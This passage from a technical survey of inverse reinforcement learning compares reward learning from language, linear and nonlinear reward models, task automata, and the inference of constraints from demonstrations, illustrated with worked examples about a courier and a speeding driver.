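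Armstrong's remedy is to let the learner add a feature from a short list of plausible candidates. The list is needed because the learner could always construct a feature that records every difference between its behaviour and the expert's, which would be useless in a new situation. The learner ranks the candidates by how well they separate the expert's actions from its own in the same states, adds the best one and solves the problem again. If it first adds a feature for speeding up by 2, it will still brake by 2, but it can add a feature for that in the next round. It could also ask a person to approve each candidate. Armstrong works through the example by hand and reports no experiments. He does not specify how to produce the list, but mentions a Bayesian prior and a neural network as possibilities.

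### Matching commands to rewards

A learner can also use words to identify the reward, once it knows what they mean. Vroman proposed learning their meaning from verbal commands paired with demonstrations. Her test environment is a grid of rooms with coloured carpets, where the agent can push toys around. Maximum likelihood IRL infers a reward for each task from the demonstrations. The system then estimates how often each word occurs in commands for each task. When it receives a new command, it chooses the reward under which the command's words are most probable.

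Vroman trained the system on six sentences, three for taking a star to the green room and three for just going there. The words of a new command, "Go to green room", were about 480 times as probable under the task of just going there, and the agent chose correctly. The words of "Go with the star to green" were still about 25 times as probable under that task, so the agent left the star behind. The system ignores word order and sentence structure, and it gave too much weight to the word "go". Vroman had not finished building the full system, so these two commands illustrate the idea but don't properly test it.

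Later researchers moved from commands to less direct language. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) infers rewards from people's ordinary comments during a task, and its best model came close to human performance. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker who chooses words both to get the right action now and to describe the reward behind it.

### Features from words, weights from demonstrations

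A language model can propose the features that Armstrong's learner would have to guess. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses words to choose the features of a linear reward and demonstrations to set their weights. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and its owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The language model (GPT-4o) can make three kinds of edit: add a feature for distance to the laptop, generalise that feature to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. It also writes the code that computes each new feature. The learner then fits the weights by maximum entropy IRL.

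The researchers tested FLEX on 9-by-9 grids. In one version, the robot has to avoid a stove and a kettle, while a fridge makes no difference. Each of the seven scenarios started with different faults in the feature set. The scores below are averages over five random layouts, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. One rival method can only add features, another starts with a long list and can only remove them, and a third asks the language model to rewrite the whole set at once.

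| Edits needed | Adding only | Removing only | Rewriting at once | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Remove and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

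The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods limited to one kind of edit were bound to do poorly. The comparison with rewriting in one step is more informative, because that method could in principle make any edit. Its scores vary from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests the language model is more reliable when it answers several narrow questions.

The researchers also had 12 people type corrections for a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding-only method for understanding their intent, performing the task and avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers told participants which preference to teach and showed them the ideal trajectory. People who have to work out what is wrong may give less useful corrections.

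FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. It also uses words only to choose features, so "stay even further away from the laptop" has no direct effect on that feature's weight. For the courier, "keep off the railway line" would produce a feature rather than a ban, and the demonstrations might leave its weight undetermined, as they did for gravel.

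### Resolving ambiguous instructions and demonstrations

Instructions are often too vague to identify a feature. If someone says only "Stay away", the robot can't tell what to avoid. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the demonstration to interpret the instruction. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path and suggests a fuller version of the instruction, such as "Stay away from the table". The model then identifies which of the 19 numbers describing the robot and its surroundings are relevant. The reward is a neural network, and training penalises changes in its output when an irrelevant number changes.

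In simulated tests in which a robot arm delivers a mug, a method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations for comparable performance. The language model's clarifications were correct 76.4% of the time, on six simple preferences that each involved one object. (For training, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the results with vague instructions are somewhat optimistic.)

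They also collected 1,200 demonstrations from two experts on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 44.8% smaller with the new method than with the older one. With perfect information about which numbers were relevant, the gap was 59.4% smaller, so the language model's mistakes removed about a quarter of the possible improvement.

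Demonstrations can be vague too. A person who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature an attention level βᵢ as well as a weight θᵢ. The probability of a path depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person was indifferent to a feature or not attending to it. The learner looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

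In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations raised the normalised reward by 0.021 when the robot first named a feature. They lowered it by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. The difference is statistically significant but small on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot always named the right feature, and the researchers used this knowledge to weight the new demonstrations, so the study doesn't test whether the learner can find the right question. In simulation, the method did better than asking random questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses the same uncertainty in a linear reward by asking people about their preferences.

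### What the learner can check

A formula lets the learner test every run against the requirements. Subgoals, partial goals and instructions in words require less from the person, or at least something different, but they only allow weaker checks.

| Form | What the person must know | What the learner can check | What guarantee survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | Which states a run must pass through | Whether it reaches each one in time | None about the reward |
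| Partial goal | The relative size of some weights | Whether those weights can explain the expert's behaviour | The expert's performance, if no feature is missing |
| Words | What was wrong with the last attempt | Whether the new reward fits the demonstrations | The same as for a partial goal, if the reward is linear and the language model found the right features |

Partial goals require the most precise knowledge, but they can reveal an error. If the stated weights send the rocket to the station in 9 turns and the expert takes 12, the difference shows that the weights leave something out. A wrong interpretation of instructions in words, however, can go unnoticed. If the robot's owner cares only about her laptop and no other electronics appear in the demonstrations, a feature for laptops and a feature for all electronics fit the demonstrations equally well.

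Someone can still read the list of features and correct it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) extends this check to the whole reward, which a language model writes as a program after seeing expert demonstrations. People can inspect and run the program, which is much harder to do usefully with a neural network's weights. But the courier's manager would still have to notice if the program left out the railway line.

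## Whether a linear reward is enough

If the courier minds mud twice as much when she is carrying a parcel, a linear reward with a single weight on mud cannot represent her preference. But a linear reward brings a performance guarantee and an easier optimisation problem. Whether it is too restrictive depends on which features the learner has.

### The guarantee from matching features

Real learners match the expert's feature expectations only approximately, and Abbeel and Ng prove that coming close is good enough. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that μ(π) lies within a distance ε of them. Scale the true weights θ, which nobody knows, so that their length is at most 1. Then

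|V^π − V^E| = |θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| = |θ·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. Only the length of θ appears, so the result holds for all possible weights at once.

The driver crosses 6 cells of road instead of 4 cells of grass. A learner that chooses the grass route one time in ten averages 5.4 road cells and 0.4 grass cells. These averages differ from the driver's 6 and 0 by 0.6 and 0.4, a distance of about 0.72. The learner's value therefore differs from hers by at most about 0.72 for any weights of length 1, and by only 0.09 if grass is twice as bad as road.

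The guarantee covers performance in the environment where the learner matched the features. Abbeel and Ng say that it doesn't mean the learner has found the true weights.

Linearity also limits how much data the learner needs. With k features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng show that it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

demonstrations to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear. Going from 64 features to 128 multiplies the requirement by about 2.2 (for δ = 0.05), whereas a larger map with the same features leaves it unchanged. In their test on a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 regions, the algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied her actions. It needed fewer still when they told it which regions had a non-zero reward.

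### An easier problem, and weights to read

Maximum causal entropy IRL benefits from linearity in another way. Its weights minimise the function

g(θ) = max over π of [ H(π) + θ·μ(π) ] − θ·μ(D)

where H(π) is the causal entropy. This is the dual of the feature-matching problem, meaning the same problem restated in terms of the multipliers. Like the objective in Djeumou and colleagues' method, g is a maximum of linear functions of θ and therefore convex, so a solver that goes downhill can't get stuck at a merely local minimum if it solves the forward problem exactly at each step.

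This holds even with random transitions, because the demonstrations enter g only through their feature totals. The likelihood of a few demonstrations, by contrast, may not be convex in that case. But g is convex in θ only because the reward is linear in θ, and replacing θ·φ with a neural network generally destroys this convexity. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) observe that most existing approaches solve a nonconvex problem, which is a drawback where results must be robust and reproducible. They discuss a convex formulation instead.

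The remaining attraction is that a person can read a short list of weights. Abbeel and Ng tested this in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm had 15 features. These are some of the learned weights for three of the styles:

| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, keep right if possible | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |
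| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 |
| Middle lane: stay there and ignore other cars | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 |

The signs mostly make sense. Collisions are bad for the nice driver and good for the nasty one. But the nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, and the two weights are practically equal. The third driver had no stated reason to dislike the right lane almost twice as much as the left. Someone reading these numbers would learn what the driver broadly wanted and could easily be misled about the details. (Abbeel and Ng claim no guarantee for the weights, only that they generally make intuitive sense.)

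### When two features interact

The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's features. If it is not, we can write it as the closest weighted sum plus an error, and let ρ be the largest size of that error in any state. Abbeel and Ng state that the learner's loss is then at most proportional to ρ. To see why, note that the errors can add or subtract at most ρ/(1 − γ) from any policy's value. A learner that matches features to within ε can therefore do worse than the expert by at most

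ε + 2ρ/(1 − γ)

So a small error ρ does little harm. But ρ can be large even when the list includes every relevant feature, because a weighted sum misses interactions between features.

Imagine a driver who enjoys speeding, except near the police. Her reward in each step is:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Road clear | 0 | 1 |
| Police near | 0 | −1 |

The learner has two features, "fast" and "police near", and a constant. Under any linear reward, speeding up changes the reward by the weight on "fast", whether or not the police are near. The true change is +1 on a clear road and −1 near the police, so no single weight fits both cases. The linear reward with the smallest maximum error is 0.5 on a clear road and −0.5 near the police, at either speed. It gives "fast" a weight of zero and is wrong by 0.5 in all four combinations of speed and police presence.

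Suppose the police are near half the time, whatever the driver does. She speeds only on the clear stretches, so she is fast half the time and earns 0.5 per step on average. A learner that speeds only near the police is also fast half the time, so it matches her feature expectations but earns −0.5 per step on average. The gap of 1 per step is the largest the bound allows, 2ρ. A learner trained with maximum causal entropy would choose its speed at random, which also matches the features and earns 0 on average.

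One extra feature solves the problem. Let "fast and police" be 1 when both are true. Then the reward is

R = fast − 2 (fast and police)

which is linear again. Abbeel and Ng make the general point that a separate feature for every state and action would allow any reward at all. "Linear" restricts the reward only in relation to a list of features, and a person normally has to write the list. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible triples. Adding them all would make the reward flexible, but it would also give up most of the saving in demonstrations, and nobody could read the result. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, describe the same trade-off: features designed by hand give the reward structure, at the cost of more engineering.

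### What a task specification changes

For some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current cell is enough, whether or not it is linear. Consider three cells in a row, A, S and B, with the agent starting in S. The task is to visit A and then B. The run S, A, S, B completes the task, but S, B, S, A does not. Both runs contain S twice and each of the other cells once, so without discounting they earn the same total from any reward on cells. Discounting or rewards on actions could give the runs different totals, but the agent would still need to take two different actions in the same state, S, as at the courier's junction. A neural network that receives only the current cell has the same problem.

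In the product MDP, a linear reward is enough. The automaton has three states: nothing visited, A visited, and done. Define two features, one for each transition:

- g₁ is 1 when the automaton moves from "nothing visited" to "A visited";
- g₂ is 1 when it moves from "A visited" to "done".

With R = g₂, the successful run receives a reward of 1 and the other run receives 0. The agent cannot collect the reward twice because the automaton never leaves "done". When moves can fail, the feature for an action is the probability that the action triggers the transition. Two of the five features in Wen, Papusha and Topcu's grid experiment have this form.

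A specification can also supply a missing conjunction. If someone writes "never fast near the police", the formula contains the interaction, so the learner doesn't have to discover it. This works well for a strict rule, but less well if our driver would speed past a police car when late for a train, because she is then weighing the risk against the delay.

A linear reward can represent preferences that change during the task if each feature has a separate weight for each automaton state. For example, mud can have a larger penalty when a courier is carrying a parcel. Five features and six automaton states then require 30 weights. Memarian and colleagues avoided designing combinations of features and states by using a neural reward that takes the automaton state as an input.

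### Building conjunctions automatically

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents FIRL, an algorithm that looks for the useful combinations itself. A person supplies a large collection of simple component features, such as "speed is 1" or "in the middle lane". FIRL starts without any reward features and alternates between looking for a reward that fits the demonstrations and building logical conjunctions of components to express that reward. It leaves out components that don't help explain the expert's behaviour.

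The method in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* outputs the features it constructs as well as the reward. The paper describes transplanting the reward into a new environment, which requires only that the component features have a meaning there. For example, a weight on "fast and police" applies wherever someone can measure speed and detect police cars, whereas a list of rewards for cells 1 to 1,000 is useless on another map.

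Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with other methods on a simulated highway. The "lawful" expert drives fast except in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drives fast except near police cars. Maximum margin planning (MMP) and Abbeel and Ng's method learn linear rewards. MMPBoost starts from MMP and adds decision trees as nonlinear features.

| Method | Lawful: mispredicted actions | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: mispredicted actions | Outlaw: average speed |
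|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.410 | 0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 1.068 | 26.7% | 1.056 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.054 | 39.3% | 1.055 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 1.053 | 41.4% | 1.053 |

FIRL mispredicts the lawful expert's actions only about 4 percentage points less often than MMP, but their behaviour differs more than this suggests. The MMP policy drives a short distance and then slows to the lowest speed, so it misses the main thing the expert wants. Average speed can also be misleading. The version of MMPBoost that started from a speed feature matches the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places but sometimes speeds in the right lane.

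The row for ordinary MMPBoost is the most useful one for judging linearity, because its reward is nonlinear and it did no better than linear MMP. Levine and colleagues blame the many irrelevant features, which neither method can discard. FIRL both discards features and combines them into conjunctions, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from the combining. A linear method with good feature selection might have closed part of the gap.

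### Gaussian processes

A year later, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the weighted sum altogether. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here it encodes the expectation that states with similar features have similar rewards. For two states with feature values x and y, the similarity is

k(x, y) = β exp( −½ Σᵢ λᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

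λᵢ controls how much feature i matters. If it is zero, two states can differ in that feature and still have identical rewards. The algorithm (GPIRL) learns the λᵢ together with the rewards of a sample of states. It fits both to the demonstrations, using the same softmax model as maximum entropy IRL and a prior that favours simple reward functions, and works out the other states' rewards from their similarity to the sample. The problem is no longer convex, so the researchers restarted the search from several random points.

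The first test of GPIRL uses a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. A cell within 3 cells of one colour has a positive reward if it is also within 2 cells of another colour, and a negative reward if it is not. All other cells have zero reward. This reward has the same structure as the police example. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL consistently found rewards that led to policies as good as those for the true reward. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more demonstrations but still did worse than GPIRL, even with a prior that pushed unimportant weights towards zero.

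The second test is a highway where the expert drives as fast as possible, but never at more than double the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of the police. When the features were yes-or-no distance thresholds, GPIRL was only modestly better than the linear methods on the highways used for training, but much better on new random highways. A linear reward can evidently approximate an interaction on one map by using features that happen to coincide with it there, but may fail on a new map where they no longer do. Testing only on the training map may therefore overstate how well linear rewards work.

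Levine and colleagues say that they chose tests that are hard for linear methods, and that they would expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as their own method if it were given features in which the reward is linear. So the results show how much worse a linear reward does when its features leave out an important interaction, but not how often that happens in real tasks.

### Neural rewards

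A neural network can learn conjunctions without being given a list of candidates. In the police example, a single hidden unit can represent the conjunction by computing max(0, fast + police − 1), which equals 1 only when both features are 1. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) proposes neural rewards to overcome the limits of linear models. The network still takes features as input, so its reward can carry over to other scenarios with the same features.

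Training changes less than one might expect. Let d_D(s, a) and d_π(s, a) be the discounted visit counts in the demonstrations and under the current policy. The direction in which to change the parameters θ of any differentiable reward is

Σ ( d_D(s, a) − d_π(s, a) ) ∂R_θ(s, a)/∂θ

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For a linear reward, the derivative is φ(s, a), and the formula reduces to demonstrated minus expected features. For a neural network, the same difference in visits flows back through the layers. The learner gives up the convex problem and the readable weights. It may also need much more data: Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, remark that deep IRL methods often require many demonstrations and trials when they learn a reward from scratch.

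### Learning the features elsewhere

Abdulhai and colleagues keep the linear reward and learn its features from other tasks. Their method, BASIS, first trains on a set of tasks whose rewards it can observe. A neural network produces features φ that all the tasks share, and each task k has its own weights wₖ, so its reward is approximately wₖ·φ. A second network learns the successor features ψ(s, a), which are the feature expectations after taking action a in state s. Since the value of an action is then w·ψ(s, a), BASIS can evaluate new weights quickly. When a demonstrator shows a new task, BASIS starts from the average of the old weights. It then adjusts the weights and ψ to make the demonstrator's actions likely, while keeping ψ consistent with φ.

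In one test, the agent practised picking one kind of fruit at a time. The demonstrator then showed a preference of 80% for red fruit and 20% for orange. BASIS did better than three other methods while using less than a third as many demonstrations, both there and in two driving simulations. After 10,000 demonstrations of fruit picking, its policy still earned 15 less reward than the expert's 40.

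The fruit task suits a linear reward, because a preference for a mixture is close to a weighted sum of the practised tasks. A demonstrator who wanted red fruit only after orange fruit would be harder to represent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrations, and the method also assumes that all the tasks share the same dynamics. The experiments include no linear reward with hand-written features, so we can't tell from them whether designing tasks instead of features is worthwhile.

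Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, learn features while they train the policy. Among weights of a fixed length, those that most favour the expert over the learner point in the direction

w ∝ μ_E − μ(π)

The method improves the policy under these weights, recalculates the difference and repeats. Abbeel and Ng's simpler "projection" algorithm sets its weights in almost the same way, but its features are given in advance and it solves the forward problem completely in each round. On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, the new method's average normalised return was 16% higher than its competitors'. It used only the states the expert passed through, not her actions.

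The choice of features still mattered. Features trained to predict the next state worked best overall. Features from a randomly initialized network did well on tasks with a four-legged robot but poorly on the others. The result also applies only to imitation. As the learner approaches the expert, the difference μ_E − μ(π) shrinks to zero, so successful training doesn't produce a reward that can be inspected or reused.

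### Linear structure in large state spaces

Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features because they seek only a good policy. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) ask whether linearity also helps a learner find the feasible set, which is the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal. They study linear MDPs, in which both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in known features.

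A linear reward is not enough for learning the feasible set. They prove that the learner still needs expert data at least proportional to the number of states, even if it can ask what the expert does in any state. A reward is feasible only if it explains the expert's choices in all the states she reaches, so a learner that hasn't seen her choice in one of them can't tell which rewards to exclude. This problem doesn't arise if the learner already knows her whole policy.

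Lazzati and colleagues also warn that with linear rewards, the feasible set may contain only the all-zero reward. The police example comes close to this. The driver speeds on a clear road, so the weight on "fast" can't be negative, and she slows down near the police, so it can't be positive. The weight must therefore be zero, which makes her indifferent to speed. The paper's formal condition is too broad. Under it, only the zero reward is left if no hyperplane separates the features of all her chosen actions from those of all her rejected ones. But optimality depends only on how actions compare within the same state. For example, in a one-step problem with a single feature, the feature could be 0.2 for the chosen action and 0.1 for the rejected one in one state, and 0.4 and 0.3 in another. No threshold separates 0.2 and 0.4 from 0.1 and 0.3, yet a weight of 1 makes both choices optimal.

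One solution is to grade rewards instead of accepting only perfect ones. A reward's score is the value of the best policy minus the value of the expert's policy, both measured under that reward. Suppose the expert likes a muffin (1) slightly more than a cake (0.99), hates soup (−1), and always takes the muffin. A candidate reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake scores 0.01, and one that likes only the soup (1 for the soup, −1 for the others) scores 2. The feasible set excludes both candidates, although the first is almost right. The score can miss large mistakes about options the expert never takes. For example, a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01.

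The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates this score for any proposed reward and accepts the reward if the score is below a threshold. For tasks of H steps with S states and A actions, the number of expert demonstrations that is enough grows with H³SA/ε² in general. For a linear reward with d features, it grows with H³d/ε², ignoring logarithmic terms. With 10,000 states, four actions and 20 features, SA is 40,000 and d is 20, so the bound falls by a factor of about 2,000. This is encouraging for task automata, which multiply the number of states but need not add many features.

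A linear reward, however, reduces only the amount of expert data needed. The learner must also explore the environment to learn how it works, and the amount of exploration needed stops depending on the number of states only if the transitions are linear too. Lazzati and colleagues describe the linear MDP assumption as overly strong for real applications and report no experiments.

### A comparison that would settle it

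None of these experiments isolates the effect of linearity. FIRL selects features as well as combining them, the Gaussian-process tests favour nonlinear rewards by design, and neither BASIS nor successor feature matching was tested against a good handwritten list of features.

A fair test would give every learner the same demonstrations, task automaton and basic measurements. It would compare a plain weighted sum, a weighted sum with separate weights for each automaton state, learned conjunctions and a neural network, each with a way to discard irrelevant features. The true reward should contain interactions between features in some tasks and none in others, and the number of demonstrations should range from a handful to thousands. The test would score each learned reward by the value of its policy under the true reward, on both the training map and new ones. If the plain sum did worse than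 the others only when the formula did not capture the interactions, a specification and a linear reward would be enough for most purposes.

Simulated experts can't show how often people's preferences contain such interactions. To find out, researchers would have to record real couriers or drivers, fit both kinds of reward to some of their choices, and see which kind better predicts the rest.

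## What happens when the specification is wrong or incomplete

A formula can supply what a linear reward leaves out, but only if the formula is right. The courier's manager could go wrong in several ways:

- She leaves out a clause, such as the ban on the railway line.
- She adds a false clause, such as "never use the bridge", because she wrongly believes the bridge is closed.
- Her formula is right but the map has wrong labels, so a stretch of railway line counts as road.
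- The recordings violate the formula, either because the courier broke a rule or because the formula or the labels are wrong.

When a recording violates the specification, the learner can at least tell that something is wrong, although not what. If the courier never had a reason to use the bridge, the false ban fits every recording and the learner cannot detect it. A clause can also be right in some conditions and wrong in others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of cars merging on a highway, which need to keep further apart when the weather is bad and traffic is fast and sparse.

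### A missing clause

To test the effect of a missing clause, Wen, Papusha and Topcu deleted the requirement to avoid red cells on their 10-by-10 grid, trained the learner on the shorter formula and checked its policy against the full one. *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* reports that performance was only slightly worse overall, but much worse in some cells close to obstacles, such as the one in row 7, column 5. An average over all starting cells partly hides this drop.

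The paper concludes that the learner learned from the demonstrations to avoid red cells. That is possible, but the bonus for repeating recorded moves also keeps the agent away from red cells. The earlier policy with almost no weight on red still had a high average, so a high average is weak evidence that the learner restored the missing clause.

According to the paper, demonstrations can make up for a clause missing from the specification if the features can express it and it needs no extra memory. The ban on red cells meets both conditions because the learner has a feature for red cells, and the automaton doesn't need to track anything after the agent enters one, since the task has already failed.

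The effect is different if the manager forgets a clause about the depot, because the courier's junction is then a single state again, with two opposite turns. A policy that turns left with probability p makes both turns correctly with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 for any features and weights. Shehab and colleagues' method would count the opposite turns as evidence of missing memory, but a method that only fits weights treats them as noise.

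Wrong labels can corrupt the memory too. If the fourth cell of a ten-cell route is mislabeled "red", Wen and colleagues' automaton enters its failure state there. The learner then fits the remaining moves as if the demonstrator had made them after failing.

The simulated robot in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* recognises terrain correctly only 90% of the time. The learner knows this error rate, and the algorithm checks the formula against a model built from the true map, so the simulation does not test the effect of wrong labels.

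### Where the task information goes

When the formula and the recordings conflict, the outcome depends on where the method uses the formula. Suppose the courier crosses the bridge in all ten recordings, but the formula forbids crossing it, and the only alternative is a detour. Let p be the probability that the learned policy crosses the bridge.

Some methods use the formula only to extend the state space. The product MDP records that the courier has broken the rule but does not penalize her, so the learner copies her and p approaches 1. If the reward has a feature for completing the task, its weight may even become negative, because she seems to prefer failure.

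Adding a satisfaction term to the training objective creates a trade-off. The learner minimises

−10 log p − μ(1 − p)

For μ up to 10, the best p is 1 and the formula has no effect. Above that, the best p is 10/μ, so the policy crosses half the time when μ = 20 and 10% of the time when μ = 100. With twice as many recordings, μ would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the satisfaction term could lower the objective by at most 1, while reducing the probability of a single recorded move from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise it by 2.2. The formula could therefore influence the learner's choices where the recordings did not determine them, but it could hardly have outweighed the recordings where the two conflicted.

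A constraint on the policy seems stricter, since with λ = 0.9 it requires p to be at most 0.1. If wrong labels also mark the detour as forbidden, no policy can satisfy the constraint. A solver that enforces it strictly then finds no solution, so the user at least learns that something is wrong. Djeumou and colleagues instead use a slack variable with a penalty of 10 per unit of shortfall, so their solver always returns a policy.

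If the conflict persists, the slack variable lets the recordings overrule the constraint after enough training. The reward for crossing the bridge, θ, starts at zero. The courier always crosses and the policy crosses 10% of the time, so with a step size of 0.1 each update adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 to θ. The policy can't match the courier's crossing rate, so θ keeps growing. After about 87 updates it passes 7.8, and the reward for breaking the rule then exceeds the slack variable's penalty. At θ = 10, the policy crosses half the time.

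Long before that, the learned weights favor behavior that the policy mostly avoids. At θ = 5, the policy crosses 10% of the time with the formula, but would cross 99% of the time without it. An agent using only this reward in another town would almost always break the rule. Constraining the policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned weights express the requirement.

The weights can be misleading even when the recordings obey the formula. If the courier always takes the detour, the recordings contain no crossings, and the constraint has already reduced the policy's crossings to 10%, so the updates have little mismatch to correct. After ten updates, θ is only −0.1, and with that weight but without the formula, the policy would cross 47.5% of the time.

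In Djeumou and colleagues' robot experiment, the formula conflicts with the demonstrations. It forbids gravel before the goal, but the demonstrated routes often cross gravel. The learner without the formula failed to avoid gravel, while the learner with it reached the goal and avoided gravel on the way. The formula was right, since the true reward penalizes gravel by 30 and grass by only 2. A wrong formula could have overruled good demonstrations in the same way.

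### Inferring constraints instead of rewards

Another approach is to infer the missing constraints directly. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the learner already knows a basic reward, such as a penalty for distance. The learner then looks for the forbidden states, actions or features that best explain why the demonstrator didn't behave as that reward predicts.

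In the maximum entropy model, a ban removes some routes and makes all the others more probable. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. Suppose the courier has four routes and always takes the road:

| Route | Basic reward only | Bridge banned | Bridge and tunnel banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 60% | – | – |
| Tunnel | 30% | 75% | – |
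| Road | 9.5% | 23.75% | 95% |
| Footpath | 0.5% | 1.25% | 5% |

The algorithm bans the bridge, then the tunnel. The fit is measured here by the logarithm of the road's probability, and the algorithm stops when another ban would improve it by less than a threshold. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1, and banning the footpath would improve the fit by only 0.05, so the algorithm doesn't ban it. The footpath may be forbidden too, but the courier would hardly ever take it anyway.

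Without a stopping rule, the learner would forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, which is the same problem as preferring the strictest formula. Adding bans one at a time keeps the search manageable. Scobee and Sastry prove that bans chosen this way remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, every ban the algorithm inferred was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which would rarely have helped the agent. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit was excellent but many of the inferred bans were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm, which had learned its basic reward from walks without the obstacle, correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some blocked cells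 and added three false ones.

Inferring constraints from demonstrations could help repair an incomplete specification, but the basic reward must be right and every demonstration must obey the constraint. If the courier crosses the bridge once in ten runs, the algorithm can no longer ban it. The model is also exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, relax the last two conditions by learning penalties instead of bans. They subtract a weighted sum of features from the known reward and fit the weights by maximum causal entropy, so the result is again a linear reward. On random grids where 10% of actions fail, they report that the method almost never added a constraint that didn't exist. Their count is lenient because it includes only invented constraints whose estimated probability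 exceeds the true value by more than 0.2.

Missed constraints matter more for safety than the other kind of error, but Glazier and colleagues don't report how many real constraints the method missed, on the grounds that demonstrations may contain no information about them. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that both kinds of error decreased with more demonstrations.

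Other papers address the remaining assumptions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) does not assume the reward is known, yet it still proves a safety guarantee, which it shows ordinary IRL cannot provide. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, learns constraints that several tasks share. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Using several tasks should also reduce false bans, because demonstrations of one task may pass through places that another task never requires.

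### Whether inferred constraints carry over better

People who infer a constraint usually want to use it in other environments. Glazier and colleagues found that constraints from one grid helped on 50 new ones, but the learner also received 50 new demonstrations on each new grid. The test therefore shows that old constraints give a useful head start, but not that they are enough without new demonstrations.

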